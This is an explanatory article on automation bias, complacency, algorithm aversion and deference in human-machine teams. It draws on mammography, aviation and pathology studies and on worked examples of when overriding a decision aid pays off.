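# Cognitive biases in human-machine teams: automation bias, anchoring on designers' models and the belief that machines are neutral

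## What a human-machine team is and how its biases are measured

A human-machine team is a person and a programmed system that both contribute to one decision or task. The machine changes which errors the person's ordinary habits of thought produce. People tend to overlook what the machine leaves out, follow it when it is wrong, and start their own thinking from its answer. Psychologists and engineers have studied these tendencies since the 1980s, first in control rooms and cockpits, later in hospitals, and now among people who work with language models.

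A radiologist and a program that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) form a human-machine team. Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes* shows a display on which diamonds indicate calcifications, circles indicate soft-tissue lesions, and a number gives the program's risk score for the region. The radiologist looks at the image and the marks and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The program is a decision aid, a system that gives a person information, alerts, predictions or recommendations but leaves the decision to that person.

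Such aids can work well. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard practice of two readings per image. The AI also cut the reading workload by 44%. But on the cancers a program misses, radiologists may do worse with it than without it. Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they read mammograms. Sánchez reports that, on the cancers the program had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with its help.

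### From doing the task to checking it

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages at which a machine can enter a decision. The machine can gather information, as a sensor does. It can analyse the information, as the mammography program does when it scores a region for risk. It can recommend or choose a course of action, such as recalling the woman, and it can carry the action out, say by sending the recall letter. Real systems span more than one of these stages. The marks on a mammogram come from analysis, but they also influence how the radiologist gathers information. In an experiment reported by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), AI support drew readers' attention towards suspicious areas and improved their detection of cancer.

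Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. A radiologist with a better scanner still does nearly all of the reading. One who receives a recommendation has to decide whether to accept it, and one whose program acts by itself can only watch and step in. So the task moves from doing to checking, which also takes effort. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

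People are badly placed to do this checking, as Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. In Bainbridge's account, designers who regard the human operator as unreliable try to remove the operator from the system, though the designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble in operation. They automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the remaining tasks of monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

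Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice. An operator who has only been watching may no longer be an expert when they have to step in, and by then something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. Watching is also hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not stay focused for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log helps little, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

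The plant's owners install the computer because it decides better than the operator, and then ask the operator to judge whether it is deciding well. If the computer handles more variables, faster, than a person can follow, the operator cannot retrace its decisions and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. And if human judgement was not good enough for the task in the first place, it is unclear why it should have authority when the two disagree. Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". The argument is weaker for the radiologist, who can read the whole image from scratch, than for someone who sees only a system's output.

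Even when people can see the evidence, they often don't assess it from scratch. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review written with military uses in mind, concludes that people will often take the machine's recommendation first and then look for information for or against it. Person and machine then work in series. A second reader adds most to safety when that reader's judgement is independent of the first, and a person who starts from the machine's answer is less independent.

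### The errors and their names

Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. With an accurate machine, this often gives the right answer faster. It can also lead to two kinds of error, which Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the 1990s, defines much as researchers still do. An omission error is failing to notice or act on a problem because the machine did not report it, as when a radiologist misses a cancer because the program did not circle it. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong output despite other available evidence against it. For example, a program circles a harmless shadow, and the radiologist recalls the patient even though earlier images show the same shadow unchanged for years.

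Automation complacency means checking an automated process less than its failure rate and the harm a failure would cause warrant. It can go on for a long time without an error, as long as the machine happens to work. Overreliance means following a machine more than its accuracy in the case at hand justifies, and underreliance means following it less than that. A radiologist who, after a few false alarms, ignores every mark a cancer-detection program makes is underrelying on it and will miss some of the cancers it found.

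For a yes-or-no question, such as whether to recall a woman, the advice and the person's response combine into four outcomes:

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Right decision | Wrong decision; underreliance, if the person had good reason to trust the advice |
| **The advice is wrong** | Wrong decision; overreliance, if the person had good reason to doubt the advice | Right decision; the person has caught the machine's error |

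A machine's failure to flag anything counts as advice here. An unmarked mammogram implies that there is nothing to see, so a radiologist who misses a cancer because the software did not mark it (an omission error) has followed wrong advice, as has one who recalls a healthy woman because the software circled something.

The "if" in two of the table's cells matters because someone who reasonably follows a program that is right 99 times in 100 will still sometimes follow it into an error. The table also doesn't distinguish people who followed the program from people who would have made the same decision anyway. Some of the radiologists who missed the cancer when the program didn't flag it would have missed it on their own. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without the machine.

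### How researchers measure the biases

The most direct way to measure an aid's effect is to compare error rates with and without it. The MASAI researchers randomly assigned women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms to test whether screening finds more cancers with the program. Such a comparison cannot show whether the aid also caused new errors, because the average can improve while some cases get worse. In one of Skitka's simulated flight tasks, students with a monitoring aid scored higher overall than students without one, but missed more of the events that the aid failed to report.

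Taib and colleagues split the cases by whether the machine was right, which reveals the new errors. Their result has a different limit, which is that the AI erred far more often in the test than programs do in clinics. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that of the 60 mammograms in the test set, 14 had false negatives from the AI and 14 had false positives. The drop from 71% to 39% is good evidence that experienced readers, at least the ten in this experiment, can be swayed when a program flags nothing, but it is poor evidence of how many cancers are missed in practice for that reason.

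Any overall figure also depends on the mix of cases the experimenter chooses. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted radiographs, saw the AI's feedback and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 where it was wrong. If those two figures held steady, the same people using the same program would show a net gain of 4.3 points on a test set with wrong feedback in half of the cases, and 12.5 points on a set with wrong feedback in one case out of twenty.

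The other common measure tracks individual judgements to find the share of correct first judgements that wrong advice overturns. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a program's estimate beside the image. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one kind of DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, participants switched from their first answer to the program's side of the 25% threshold. Of these switches, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

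Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is 38 of the 560 assessments. The rate looks small because wrong advice can overturn a correct judgement only when the person was right and the program wrong, and the 560 include all the other cases too. If there were 150 such opportunities, the rate would be about one in four. A figure of this kind is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of.

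Two other features of the design push in the opposite direction. Estimates drift from one reading to the next, so a pathologist who answered 27% in the first round might have answered 23% in the second with no advice at all, and some of the 38 reversals may be of this sort. A control group that read the images twice unaided would show how many. The cut-off also hides part of the benefit. The participants' average error fell with the aid, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they worked without time pressure, even though their switches across the 25% line did slightly more harm than good. (For answers on a scale, researchers can also compute the weight of advice, the share of the distance towards the advice that a person moves.)

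Asking for a first answer can change behaviour. People may defend an answer they have already given, or may look harder before giving it than they would have with marks on the screen from the start. Rosbach and colleagues' two-week gap weakens this effect but also gives estimates more time to drift. The measure suits commission errors better than omission errors, since a program that always gives an estimate never leaves people without a prompt.

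Measuring complacency requires evidence other than missed cancers, such as eye tracking, because a person can check carefully and still miss a cancer. AuntMinnie reports that the readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment looked less often and for less time when they reviewed cases with false-negative AI results, which comes close to a direct observation of reduced checking. Whether they checked too little depends on how often the program misses cancers and how much harm a missed cancer does, which gaze data don't measure.

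In daily work nobody knows the right answer when a decision is made, so a hospital may instead count how often its doctors override the program. Sánchez proposes studying this override rate but warns against using it alone to measure performance. A rate near zero may mean that doctors accept the program's advice uncritically, but it may equally mean that the program is accurate and the cases are easy. A high rate may mean that doctors are tired of constant alerts.

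### From cockpits to language models

Bainbridge described the problem before it was called "automation bias". Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, began to use that term in the 1990s, when they studied how people use automated aids in simulated flight. It appears in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996). Medical researchers took up the term as decision aids reached hospitals. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) applied it to AI systems in general and argued that the bias erodes a user's ability to control the system. The mammography program gives the person a mark, whereas a language model, which generates text, gives a fluent conclusion. Sánchez suggests that a mark is easy to check, but that checking a diagnosis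 takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is a hypothesis, though it fits a trial in which doctors scored 76% on written cases with GPT-4, by now an old model, and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. AI agents, which carry out chains of steps by themselves, return the person to something like the plant operator's role, a comparison that *AI and the ironies of automation* draws at length. An agent's early mistake can also grow through many later steps before anyone looks.

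Besides automation bias, which concerns how people use a machine's outputs, the study of human-machine teams covers three other ideas. People anchor on the designer's model when their thinking stays too close to the picture of the task built into the system, including its categories, goals and normal conditions. They apply a machine heuristic when they assume that an output is objective, accurate and free of motive because a machine produced it. They treat the machine as a partner when they give it the kind of trust and loyalty they would give a colleague.

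## When following a machine is an error and when it is sound

Even a sensible user will sometimes make a mistake by following a machine, so calling a decision biased requires a standard. The fair standard is the policy that would have done best given what the person knew at the time. Researchers often use a simpler one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Both definitions depend on whether the advice was correct, which the person could not know when deciding.

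### When overriding pays

Take a question with two possible answers. A person working alone is right 60% of the time and a decision aid is right 70% of the time. Their errors are independent, so the aid is no more likely to fail on the cases that the person gets wrong. (Real errors often overlap, which changes the figures.) On average, 100 cases divide like this:

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
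| **Person right** | 42 | 18 |
| **Person wrong** | 28 | 12 |

The two disagree in 46 cases, and the aid is right in 28 of those, or about 61%. Someone who always follows the aid gets 70 cases right. Someone who overrides it in a random half of the disagreements gets 65 right, which is the 42 cases where both are right plus half of the 46. This is better than working alone but worse than always following the aid.

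*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a common measure of reliance, which counts it as over-reliance when a person starts with the right answer and switches to wrong advice. Someone who always follows the aid does this in all 18 cases where it is possible, and so gets the worst possible score. Yet no policy does better than always following the aid if people have no way to tell the disagreements where it is right from those where it is wrong.

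Overriding the aid helps when the person can tell its wrong advice from its right advice well enough. An override gains a correct answer in 18 of the disagreements and loses one in 28. If the person overrides a share *h* of the 18 and a share *f* of the 28, the score is 70 + 18*h* − 28*f*. So overriding helps only if *h* is more than 28/18, or about 1.56, times as large as *f*. Someone who overrides 60% of the wrong advice and 30% of the right advice scores 72.4, while someone with perfect judgement would score 88.

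Knowing one's own strengths works just as well. Suppose the person, who is right 60% of the time overall, is right 90% of the time in a quarter of cases and only guessing in the rest. If they can tell the two groups apart, they should keep their own answer in the first and follow the aid in the second. They will then be right 75% of the time, provided the aid is equally accurate in both groups.

All this assumes that the two mistakes are equally bad. If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, a radiologist should recall the patient whenever the chance of cancer exceeds one in ten, even if the program reports no cancer and is probably right.

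Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013; written in the late 1980s) use the same two accuracies as the earlier example in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, which went online in 2013. Their user looks at the advice before working on the problem and accepts it half the time, regardless of its quality. Otherwise, the user has to solve the problem in the time left and is only 40% accurate. The user's overall accuracy is 55%, below the 60% they would have reached by ignoring the aid. The person in the earlier example scored 65% because they already had their own answer when the advice arrived, so rejecting it took no extra time.

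If the user accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, the figure rises to 66%. Lehner and colleagues present this as an improvement, and it is better than working alone, but the user would get 70% by accepting everything. In another variant, the user can predict their own success 70% of the time and gives the aid the problems they expect to fail on. That yields 74.2%, better than either could do alone.

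Lehner and colleagues argue that nobody should assume, without a specific reason, that people accept good advice more often than bad, because this would mean that the weaker problem solver can outperform the stronger one before doing any work on the problem. Their argument seems too strong when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with a crossword clue, or when the person knows something the machine doesn't. Otherwise, when judging the advice takes the same skill as solving the problem, the argument is hard to fault.

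### How often to check a machine that rarely fails

Judging an operator's monitoring also requires a standard. Defining complacency as checking less than the risk warrants follows an argument Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made in 2000. An operator with several instruments to watch can look at only one at a time, and so will miss some failures even when dividing their attention as well as possible. A missed failure therefore doesn't show complacency. To show it, a researcher has to work out the best checking schedule and find that the operator checks less often. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki object that calling operators complacent blames them, when "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

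Suppose, for example, that a bottling machine fails on average once in 100 hours. After a failure it spoils $200 worth of product an hour until the operator checks it. Each check costs $4 of the operator's time and always reveals any failure. If the operator checks every *T* hours, the checks cost 4/*T* dollars an hour. A failure starts, on average, halfway between two checks, so it runs for *T*/2 hours and costs 100*T* dollars. Since this happens on average once in 100 hours, the expected loss from spoiled product is *T* dollars an hour.

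| Hours between checks | Cost of checking, per hour | Expected loss from failures, per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| 2 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| 4 | $1.00 | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| 8 | $0.50 | $8.00 | $8.50 |

The best interval between checks is two hours. An operator who checks that often will still let failures run for an hour on average, and on an unlucky day will lose nearly $400 of product without having made a mistake. An operator who checks only every eight hours is complacent, even in a month when nothing breaks.

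If the machine becomes four times as reliable, the best interval between checks doubles to four hours. In general, the best interval is the square root of 2*c*/(*rL*), where *c* is the cost of a check, *r* the failure rate per hour and *L* the loss per hour of undetected failure. A sensible operator would therefore check a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one, so an experiment that finds people doing this has not, from that alone, shown an error.

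How much an operator loses by checking the machine also depends on what else they could be doing. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, concludes that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Operators lose the most by checking the automated task under those conditions, so some of the reduced checking in these experiments may have been reasonable.

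*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to settle the matter for one flight simulation by calculating the best way to divide attention and applying the result to data from earlier participants. People with constantly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently than the others, but they became more efficient over time, which would be unexpected if growing complacency were the cause. Oddly, the best strategy in this model is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas in the bottling example it changes. A verdict of complacency is therefore only as reliable as the cost model behind it. It should also take into account what the operator could have known, because someone who sees no failures in a few hours can hardly tell whether a machine fails once in 100 hours or once in 400.

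### Rejecting a machine that is more accurate

People also make the opposite error and reject a machine that predicts better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to predict how well business students had done, using data from their applications. Some participants first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw how each turned out, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more predictions. The model's forecasts earned $1.78 on average and the participants' own earned $1.38, but people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not.

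The same thing happened when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task on which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, people who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to bet on the model, although 83% of them saw it do better. Mistakes reduced confidence in the model more than in the person. In the first study, confidence in the model fell from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale after people had watched it, while people who saw only their own, larger errors did not lose significant confidence in themselves. This comes close to a pure case of underreliance, since the participants had seen evidence that the model was better.

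Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported what looks like the reverse in *Algorithm appreciation*. They gave people identical advice under different labels, and people moved further towards it when they believed an algorithm had produced it. In a version of the airline task, 88% preferred to bet on the algorithm rather than on another participant, and 66% preferred it to their own estimate. Other researchers, asked to predict the outcome of one of the experiments, expected aversion to the algorithm.

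The two sets of results are more compatible than their titles suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Those of Dietvorst's participants who had also seen no mistakes preferred the model or were about evenly split. People became averse to the algorithm after watching it err. Aversion is also stronger when the alternative is their own judgement, which people overrate, than when it is a stranger's.

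Expertise seems to make people more likely to reject good advice from a machine. Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals with 301 members of the public on forecasts such as whether Britain would begin its formal exit from the European Union by a given date. The professionals gave little weight to advice of any kind, and with algorithmic advice they were less accurate than the public. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that experienced tutors went wrong despite correct AI suggestions more often than lay participants did when the AI gave only a label or highlighted parts of the text. The two groups did not differ significantly when it gave written reasons alone. Experts have better grounds than laypeople for overriding a machine, but at least in the forecasting experiment, the professionals did so more than their knowledge justified.

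Players in a recent trivia tournament made both errors, but rarely. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players formed teams with AI agents. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two agents, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. They failed to take up a correct suggestion in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and dropped a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7% of the cases where that could happen. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, which are now well out of date, so the balance between the two errors may be different today.

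The rate of missed help rose to 64.5% when one of the two agents agreed with the players' wrong answer. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. But as the team saw it, two parties had independently arrived at the same answer and one had not. Going with the majority is often the best available policy, and its failure here does not make it a bias, because the researchers selected these cases for their wrong answers.

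*The Decision to Verify* (2026) calls underreliance understudied and potentially as harmful as overreliance, citing users who hesitated to accept predictions from models far more accurate than people. It also cites experiments in which people with access to AI checked fewer facts when answering medical questions, and did worse. Which way people err depends a good deal on the setting. They are more inclined to follow a machine when they are busy, have seen no failures and feel unsure of themselves, and more inclined to refuse when they have watched it err or think they are good at the task. In one of Dietvorst's studies, people whose predictions had to fall only within 20 percentiles of the truth chose the model less often than the others because they were more confident in themselves, though no less confident in the model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016)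 found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust it even slightly.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from about 76,000 people and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied with the context and was changing quickly. They suspect that study design often produces this aversion. MIT Sloan describes another large analysis, of more than 160 studies. Its co-author Jackson Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment. These reviews mostly concern preferences, though, and a preference is not always an error, since someone who would rather hear a diagnosis from a doctor may want something other than accuracy.

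### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers debated a version of this problem before it involved machines. They disagreed about whether a layperson who learns what a more reliable source believes should replace their own reasons with that verdict or weigh the two together. Linda Zagzebski, who adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's work on political authority, defends replacement, which philosophers call preemption. The main argument for it is the arithmetic above, in which a person who always defers gets 70 cases right and one who sometimes lets their weaker judgement interfere gets 65.

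Jennifer Lackey, Katherine Dormandy and others defend weighing, or "total evidence". Lackey objects that people who have set aside all their own reasons have no way to notice when an authority tells them something absurd. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) applies the dispute to AI and leans towards weighing. It argues that users should treat an AI system's output as one reason among others and keep assessing the system's reliability instead of assuming it.

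In the 60/70 example, the two positions lead to the same choices, because a person who knows only the two averages and weighs them correctly will side with the aid in every disagreement. But the positions differ in how confident that person should be. The aid is right in 42 of the 54 cases where it and the person agree, or 78%, but in only 61% of the cases where they disagree. Someone who has discarded their own view has to assume the aid is 70% likely to be right in both situations, and so can't tell when a second opinion would be most useful.

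Weighing also lets people use facts that the machine lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book showed that simple formulas often predict better than clinicians, gave the example of a man who has just broken his leg and a formula that predicts whether he will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. A defender of preemption can answer that the verdict replaces only the reasons the source has already taken into account. This works with a human doctor, because the patient can ask what the doctor has taken into account.

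It works less well when nobody can inspect the machine's reasoning, since the person can't tell whether the machine allowed for the leg. Weighing has the same problem, because a person who adds the leg when the machine has already allowed for it counts the same fact twice and will override too often. A list of the machine's inputs would help a lot, even if the reasoning stayed hidden, because the person could treat a missing fact as new evidence and give a listed one less extra weight. A fact's presence on the list doesn't prove that the machine used it well, though.

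The decision is harder when nobody knows how accurate the machine is on the kind of case at hand. A machine that is right 70% of the time overall might be right on 75% of routine cases, which make up four fifths of the total, and on 50% of unusual ones. A person who is right 60% of the time on both kinds should follow the machine on routine cases and their own judgement on unusual ones, which would make them right 72% of the time. To do that, they have to recognise an unusual case and suspect that the machine is less accurate on it. Preemption doesn't help here, because it applies only to a source already known to be more reliable on the question. Weighing still applies, but the person has to guess the weight.

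The two views answer slightly different questions. Weighing is the better account of what a person ought to believe. Replacement is often the better working rule for a layperson who can rely on the machine's solid track record and has no special knowledge of the case, because people weigh reasons badly. The national security professionals continued to weigh their own reasons, which made them less accurate.

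### What changes as machines become more accurate

If the aid's accuracy rises to 95% and the person's stays at 60%, they disagree in 41 cases out of 100, and the aid is right in 38 of them. Overriding the aid in a random half of the disagreements now loses 17.5 correct answers per 100 cases, up from 5. Overriding helps only if the person doubts the aid almost 13 times as often when it is wrong as when it is right, and even perfect overriding would add only 3 correct answers, down from 18. For most people on most questions, deferring to the aid therefore becomes the right policy, and habitual scepticism that did little harm with a mediocre aid causes many more errors.

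The errors that remain are harder to find. The aid makes five mistakes in 100 cases. Three are among the 41 cases where it and the person disagree, and in nearly all of those the person is wrong. In the other two, the person makes the same mistake, so no disagreement prompts a second look. Developers are also likely to start by fixing the mistakes that anyone could spot.

Higher accuracy does not always justify less checking, because people tend to give better machines more important work. If the bottling machine fails a quarter as often but each hour of undetected failure costs four times as much, the best interval between checks is still two hours. The operator will find it harder to believe that the machine still needs checking this often, because far fewer checks now reveal a fault.

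## Missing what the machine does not report

An omission error usually starts with an aid that works well. People with a new monitoring aid often watch the instruments too at first. But the aid is nearly always right, and the instruments rarely show anything it has not already reported, so people turn to other work that is waiting. Before long they check the instruments only when the aid reports something, and otherwise assume that all is well. When the aid then misses a problem, nothing prompts them to look.

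When an aid reports nothing, that is poor evidence that nothing is wrong, because the screen looks the same when the aid has missed something. A false alarm at least gives the person something to check.

### An hour in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for this error in an experiment published in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the plane passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the gauges and map were always right.

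Each student faced 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students who had only the instruments missed an average of 0.18 of them (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the instruments contradicted them.

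Participants with the aid still did better overall than those without it. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, they averaged 83.0 correct responses, compared with 71.9 for the others. The aid therefore gained them about 11 correct responses and lost them about 6. If people behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would do more harm than good once it failed on about one event in five. That estimate is rough, since people would probably check a worse aid more often, and it treats all events as equally important, which they aren't in a real cockpit.

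The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of the events when it announced 94%. They expected it to miss nearly one event in five and still didn't look for the ones it missed. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints tended to miss more events.

Scanning the instruments also had little benefit. A gauge in its red zone returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student had to look at least that often to be sure of catching it, and would have found something the aid had missed only about once every eleven minutes. Whether 41% is too many misses in the strict sense depends on how serious a missed event is compared with a lapse on the joystick, which the experiment didn't define. But students without the aid caught nearly all the same events, which shows that the aid caused the misses. In a follow-up experiment,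 neither a second crew member nor a warning about these errors reduced the omissions.

### What pilots remember

Professional pilots are also susceptible. In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots used to computerised cockpits flew simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. According to Aviation Today, the displays closely resembled those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point the alerting system displayed a false engine fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs that would accompany a real fire, but almost all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

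Acting on a false alarm is a commission error, but the pilots' memories of their decisions matter for omissions too. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing how they had decided were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. For example, a pilot who knows that a fire normally raises the engine temperature might recall a high reading that never appeared.

These false memories make people's own accounts of their checking unreliable. A crew asked by an investigator whether they confirmed a warning may honestly say yes when they did not. The pilots also have less chance to learn from the mistake, because they remember following the procedure. The same could presumably happen with an omission, if someone remembers a normal reading on a gauge they never looked at, though the pilots falsely remembered signs that supported an alarm.

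### Competing tasks and error-free use

In their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain both kinds of error with a single model of attention. A person has a limited amount of attention to divide among tasks. How much of it goes to checking the automated task depends on how reliable and consistent the system is, on the person's state and general attitude to automation, and on how much else the person has to do.

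People miss an automated system's failures mainly when they have other work to do. In the early 1990s, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people track a target and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engines. The participants missed many of that system's failures, especially when its reliability had stayed constant. They caught nearly all of the failures when monitoring the engine system was their only task.

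Experience then strengthens the habit. Each time someone skips a check and nothing goes wrong, checking seems less necessary, so the person does less of it. Noticing a failure can lower their trust and make them check again, but someone who has stopped checking misses the failure. Skitka's results fit this account. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, perhaps because those who checked saw more of its mistakes.

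The model also covers people who look at the right instrument without taking in what it shows because their attention is elsewhere. An eye tracker still records a check, so gaze data can make people seem more careful than they were.

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that practice alone does not remove it. In one experiment they discuss, experienced air traffic controllers used an aid that predicted when aircraft would come too close to each other. When the aid failed to predict a conflict, the controllers were worse at detecting it than when they worked without the aid. On this model, there is no reason to expect practice to help, because operators practising with a reliable system can usually skip a check without harm, and expertise doesn't make a check more likely to reveal a fault.

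The model fits the 1999 experiment less well in two respects. If the aid had freed attention for other work, the students who had it should have done better on the joystick task, but the two groups didn't differ significantly there, and they rated the session as equally difficult. The students with the aid also began to miss events within about an hour, even though it failed 12 times in 100, so people can stop checking without a long period of error-free use, though such a period may make them check less.

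### Cancers without a mark

The mammography program is a harder test of the idea, because the radiologist can see the whole image and reading it is the main task. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave 20 British readers 60 sets of mammograms with a program's marks. Thirty of the women had cancer, and the researchers chose the cases so that the program had missed 20 of these cancers. It had marked only the wrong places in 11 of the missed cases and nothing in the other 9.

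The readers caught so few of the cancers that the researchers wondered whether the cases were simply too hard. They therefore showed the same images to 19 other readers, without any marks. These are the shares of correct decisions in the two groups:

| | Readers with the program's marks | Readers without them |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancer, marked correctly** | 81% | 90% |
| **Cancer, only other places marked** | 53% | 66% |
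| **Cancer, nothing marked** | 21% | 46% |
| **Healthy, something marked** | 92% | 87% |
| **Healthy, nothing marked** | 94% | 88% |

The cases were hard. Experienced readers who studied them afterwards could not see some of the cancers even when they knew where to look, and the researchers judged six to be undetectable on a mammogram. Excluding those six, readers caught 33% of the unmarked cancers with the program and 54% without it, but only five unmarked cancers are left, too few to measure the gap precisely.

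A bigger weakness is that the researchers didn't assign readers to the two conditions at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Qualifications don't explain the gap, since more of the readers with the program were radiologists (12 of 20, compared with 6 of 19 without it). But the readers with the program seem to have been less inclined to recall anyone, as they cleared more of the healthy women and caught fewer cancers of every kind, including the correctly marked ones. This could explain part of the gap, though the gap is widest where the program marked nothing. Some twenty years later, Taib and colleagues found a similar drop when they tested the same readers with and without AI.

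The readers also had a good reason to find an unmarked image reassuring. All of them had used the program in an earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases contained six to eleven unmarked healthy cases and only one or two unmarked cancers, so at most a quarter of the unmarked cases in a set were cancers. The share would be far smaller in ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. In the new set, a third of the unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody had told the readers that the program would do worse on this set.

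Ten of the 20 filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Four had not noticed the change and said the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer marks seemed distracting.

### Several causes behind one error

People often attribute results like these to over-reliance or complacency and respond with more training. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, object that these terms cover several causes, some of which involve no trust in the machine. In their mammography work, they found harm from the program even among readers who reported mistrusting it.

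Some readers miss a suspicious area because they stop searching too early, as described above. They see no marks and have learned that unmarked images are nearly always healthy. Others may find the area but decide that it must be harmless because the program didn't mark it. However, the makers built the program to point out places to look, not to diagnose, and the procedure forbade readers to withdraw a recall after seeing the marks.

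Readers may also become stricter about what counts as suspicious. A screening service can recall only a limited number of women, so if the program's marks lead to extra recalls, readers have to reduce recalls elsewhere. They may do this, perhaps without realizing it, by dismissing borderline cases that the program did not mark. A reader using the program can then catch more cancers overall but miss some that the same reader would have caught alone.

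Readers also spend time working out why each false mark is there, which leaves less time for the rest of the image. They may mistake a correct mark for another false one if the marks around it are obviously false. Making the program more sensitive usually produces more false marks, so it may cause readers to miss cancers that the program has found.

These causes call for different remedies. If a hospital requires readers to record a decision before the marks appear, they should be less likely to stop searching early, since they won't yet know which images are unmarked. The extra step may make the time pressure worse. The requirement may also do nothing about the stricter standard, because a reader who expects the program to catch the serious cases can record "no recall" and wait for the marks. When a reader finds a suspicious area and then dismisses it, the record helps only if the hospital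 also enforces the rule against withdrawing a recall.

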